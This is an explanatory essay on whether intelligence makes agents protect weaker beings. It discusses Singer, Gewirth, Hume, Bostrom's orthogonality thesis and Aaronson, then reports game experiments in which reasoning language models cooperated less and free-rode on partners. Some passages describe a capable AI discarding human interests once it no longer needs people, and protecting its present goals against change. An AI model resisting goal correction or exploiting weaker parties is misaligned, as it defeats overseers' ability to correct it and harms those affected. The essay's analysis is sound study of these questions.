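Ability could lead to helping in several ways, and they don't all depend on the same things.

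| How ability could increase helping | When the weaker party can't repay |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that cooperation will pay | No effect |
| The agent gains a reputation for kindness | Works only while someone who matters is watching |
| The agent learns the values of those around it | Depends on whether they value the weak |
| Helping becomes easier | Works only if the agent already cares a little |
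| The agent comes to care more | Still works |

As before, an agent helps when α*B* > *c*, where α is the weight it gives to others' welfare, *B* is the benefit to them and *c* is the cost to the agent. A more able agent can find better ways to help, which raises *B*, and can also lower *c*. But if α is zero, α*B* stays zero however large *B* becomes.

By contrast, an agent with even a slight concern for the weak will spend $1 to bring them $1,000 worth of benefit, as long as α is above 0.001. A very capable agent might have many opportunities like that, so it could treat us well without caring about us nearly as much as we care about each other. However, greater ability also gives the agent more valuable ways to use its time and resources. It might lose nothing at first by leaving alone the land people live on, but lose a great deal once it had a profitable use for that land.

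An AI system that relies on people for electricity and repairs has a selfish reason to treat them well, just as a player in a repeated game has a selfish reason to cooperate. That reason weakens as the system needs people less. Greater intelligence would protect the weak regardless of circumstances only if it increased concern for others, and the human evidence that it does is modest. That evidence is mainly self-ratings of altruism in Sweden and the weak link between intelligence and lower callousness.

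### Singer's argument that reasoning widens concern

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer gives a reason to expect thinking itself to increase concern for others. In his account, our ancestors evolved a tendency to help relatives and repay favours, which explains kindness within a small group. But people who live together also have to justify their conduct to each other, and "because it benefits me" gives the others no reason to accept it. A person who wants their agreement must give a reason that would count just as much if their positions were reversed.

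Once she argues in this way, Singer thinks, her reasoning can take her further than she intended. If her pain matters because of how it feels, then equal pain matters just as much when the sufferer is a stranger, a foreigner or a member of another species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, since a person who steps on can't tell in advance how far it will carry her. For example, people began to count for practical purposes, and the logic of numbers led them to mathematics that nobody had set out to find.

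This account fits much of what we know about people. They give reasons for what they do, and many feel uncomfortable when someone points out that they are inconsistent. Many societies have extended legal protection to people they once excluded. If the account is right, more intelligent people should have somewhat wider moral circles.

However, Singer's argument depends on more than logic. It assumes an agent who has to justify herself to others. An agent that nobody could hold to account wouldn't have to do this, and the weakest beings, such as infants and chickens, never ask for reasons. Singer could answer that once an agent starts reasoning this way, the reasoning also covers chickens, but a sufficiently powerful agent might never start.

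The other difficulty is that a principle can apply equally to everyone without requiring concern for others. "Everybody should pursue their own interests" treats all people alike, and a consistent egoist can accept it. She must agree that her neighbour would be right to put himself first, but that doesn't commit her to helping him.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that egoism is inconsistent. Anyone who acts for a purpose, he reasoned, needs freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. Her only basis for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes, so she contradicts herself unless she grants every other agent the same right. Myers and Everett cite a 2008 paper in which Waser used this principle to argue that AI systems would converge on certain moral systems under only mild constraints. Gewirth's argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to having a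 right to it. An egoist can say that she needs freedom and intends to keep it, without claiming that anyone else has a duty to respect it. Even if the argument succeeds, it protects agents, so it is unclear whether it covers infants and many animals.

Moral realists, who believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, can instead argue that a better reasoner is more likely to discover truths of any kind, presumably including moral ones. Some realists add that nobody can fully grasp a moral reason without being moved by it, much as Socrates held that no one knowingly does wrong. To conclude that a very intelligent agent would protect weaker beings, you need three claims: that it would discover the moral truths, that they would motivate it, and that they require concern for the weak. If you think each claim is 70% likely and independent of the others, the probability that all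 three are true is only about 34%.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs can't make anyone act without a desire. If you believe the building is on fire and the stairs lead outside, you will run down them only if you want to live. You can use reason to work out how to get what you want, but not to choose your ultimate aims.

A follower of Hume can accept that reasoning has widened many people's moral circles. Someone who hates suffering may stop eating fish after learning that they feel pain, while someone who doesn't care about suffering can learn the same fact and keep eating them. Most humans have at least some sympathy, so better reasoning may make them kinder on average, and the human correlation fits Hume's view as well as it fits Singer's. The two views differ about agents that have no sympathy.

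*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies a similar idea to artificial agents. Its orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, something the agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine could, for example, devote itself to counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

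The thesis would follow easily from Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could still have other desires strong enough to override them. It could also be extremely good at planning without forming those beliefs, or its mind could be so unlike ours that it contains nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

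He answers moral realists in a similar way, using Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. On a Monday, the man would rather have agony the next day than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning to have his pain on Tuesdays. Likewise, even if a fully rational agent would have to follow moral truths, an agent might be very good at getting what it wanted without following them.

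You could object that Bostrom's conclusion simply follows from defining intelligence as only skill at finding means, and that a richer definition might include the ability to judge which goals are worth having. But a machine that could out-plan humanity would be just as dangerous whatever we called it. Bostrom's definition also fits the evidence on humans fairly well, since Raven's matrices and conscription tests measure how well people solve the problems they are given, not how wisely they choose their goals.

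### What is possible and what is likely

The human correlation can't refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A single highly intelligent agent with no concern for others would show that this combination is possible, and a correlation of 0.15 is weak enough that many people could come close to it. Even a perfect correlation among humans would only show that intelligence and concern for others go together in minds like ours. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, with even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together.

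But the thesis isn't a claim about what is likely either. Someone could build a house without doors, but that doesn't mean we should expect many doorless houses. The name probably adds to the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. The thesis would still be true even if intelligence and concern were strongly correlated among the AI systems that people actually build.

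In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but rejects the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He therefore finds it hard to believe that a machine could master moral philosophy, even if only to deceive us, and never use it to question its own purpose.

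Aaronson's main historical example is the Second World War. He argues that the Allies won partly because their cause attracted the more intelligent and thoughtful people, while the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly second-rate. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it is only one war and the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union. Many of the scientists who helped the Allies had fled because the Nazis persecuted Jews, which would have driven them out whether or not intelligence is linked to morality.

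Aaronson's more modest claim is easier to defend. He suggests replacing orthogonality with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a name that happens to fit the human data. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores treated as vectors, so a correlation of zero corresponds to 90 degrees and a correlation of 0.15 to about 81 degrees.

Aaronson and Bostrom disagree most clearly about which goals an intelligent machine would have by default. Aaronson thinks it usually takes effort to separate great intelligence from sensible goals. Bostrom thinks a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human values. Bostrom's view is more plausible if engineers write the goal in code, and Aaronson's is more plausible if the machine learns from what people have written. The human evidence would apply best to a detailed digital copy of a person's brain, which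 might keep that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that copying or later upgrades could corrupt them.

Greater intelligence could also make goals harder to change. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it wanted something else, so it has a reason to protect its present goal. Bostrom suggests that humans often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what they value. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate. But if most intelligent agents protect their goals, an agent that started with little concern for the weak would tend to stay that way.

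### Language models in cooperation games

Researchers can now test artificial agents directly, using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these, called reasoning models, work through a problem at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same companies. Each model played every game 100 times. The table shows the average share the models gave away in a dictator game and how often they cooperated in one-shot versions of the other two games.

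| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning versions gave or cooperated less in every case. When four models played a public goods game for ten rounds, groups of only o1 earned far less than groups of only GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less.

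Li and Shirado compare this with research suggesting that people cooperate by instinct and become selfish when they think. That parallel is weak, since the effect in humans nearly vanished in later, stricter analyses. The reasoning models also gave away at least as much in the dictator game as people do on average, between 28% and 42% compared with about 28%.

It is also doubtful whether these games measure concern in a model. A model has no use for the points it gives away, whereas a person who gives away $3 can no longer spend it. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99% of its dictator games, but this could just reflect the usual answer in the text it learned from or the behaviour its developers rewarded. A reasoning model may treat the same question as an exercise in game theory, where the textbook answer is to keep everything. In one trial, when the researchers made GPT-4o reason in steps,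 its final step was to consider uncertainty and protect its own interests, although the instructions hadn't told it to.

Comparing a model with its reasoning version has the same weakness as comparing two people, since the developers may have trained the two models differently in other ways. A better test changes how much a single model reasons, but the results of such tests conflict. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly but in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it.

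*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite change in a third model, o3-mini, which contributed more to a public goods game when the researchers set it to reason harder. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. In every round, each copy could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other, or a group without that option. Reasoning models mostly contributed less than ordinary ones, averaging 5 to 13 tokens against 14 to 19.

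| Reasoning effort of o3-mini | Average contribution | Gave at least 15 tokens | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |

More reasoning made o3-mini's choices more generous on average but also more extreme, with both more large contributions and more free-riding than at low effort. The large contributions might also have come from foresight, because the game was repeated and players could punish each other.

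The models in both experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Li and Shirado also didn't tell the models how capable the other players were, and in the o3-mini experiment each model played with copies of itself, so neither study shows how a model would treat a being that it knew to be less capable. Researchers could test this by giving models tasks in which finishing the job as instructed would harm an animal or a person who cannot object. They would need to compare models with the same safety training to see whether those that reason better are more likely to notice the harm and avoid it.
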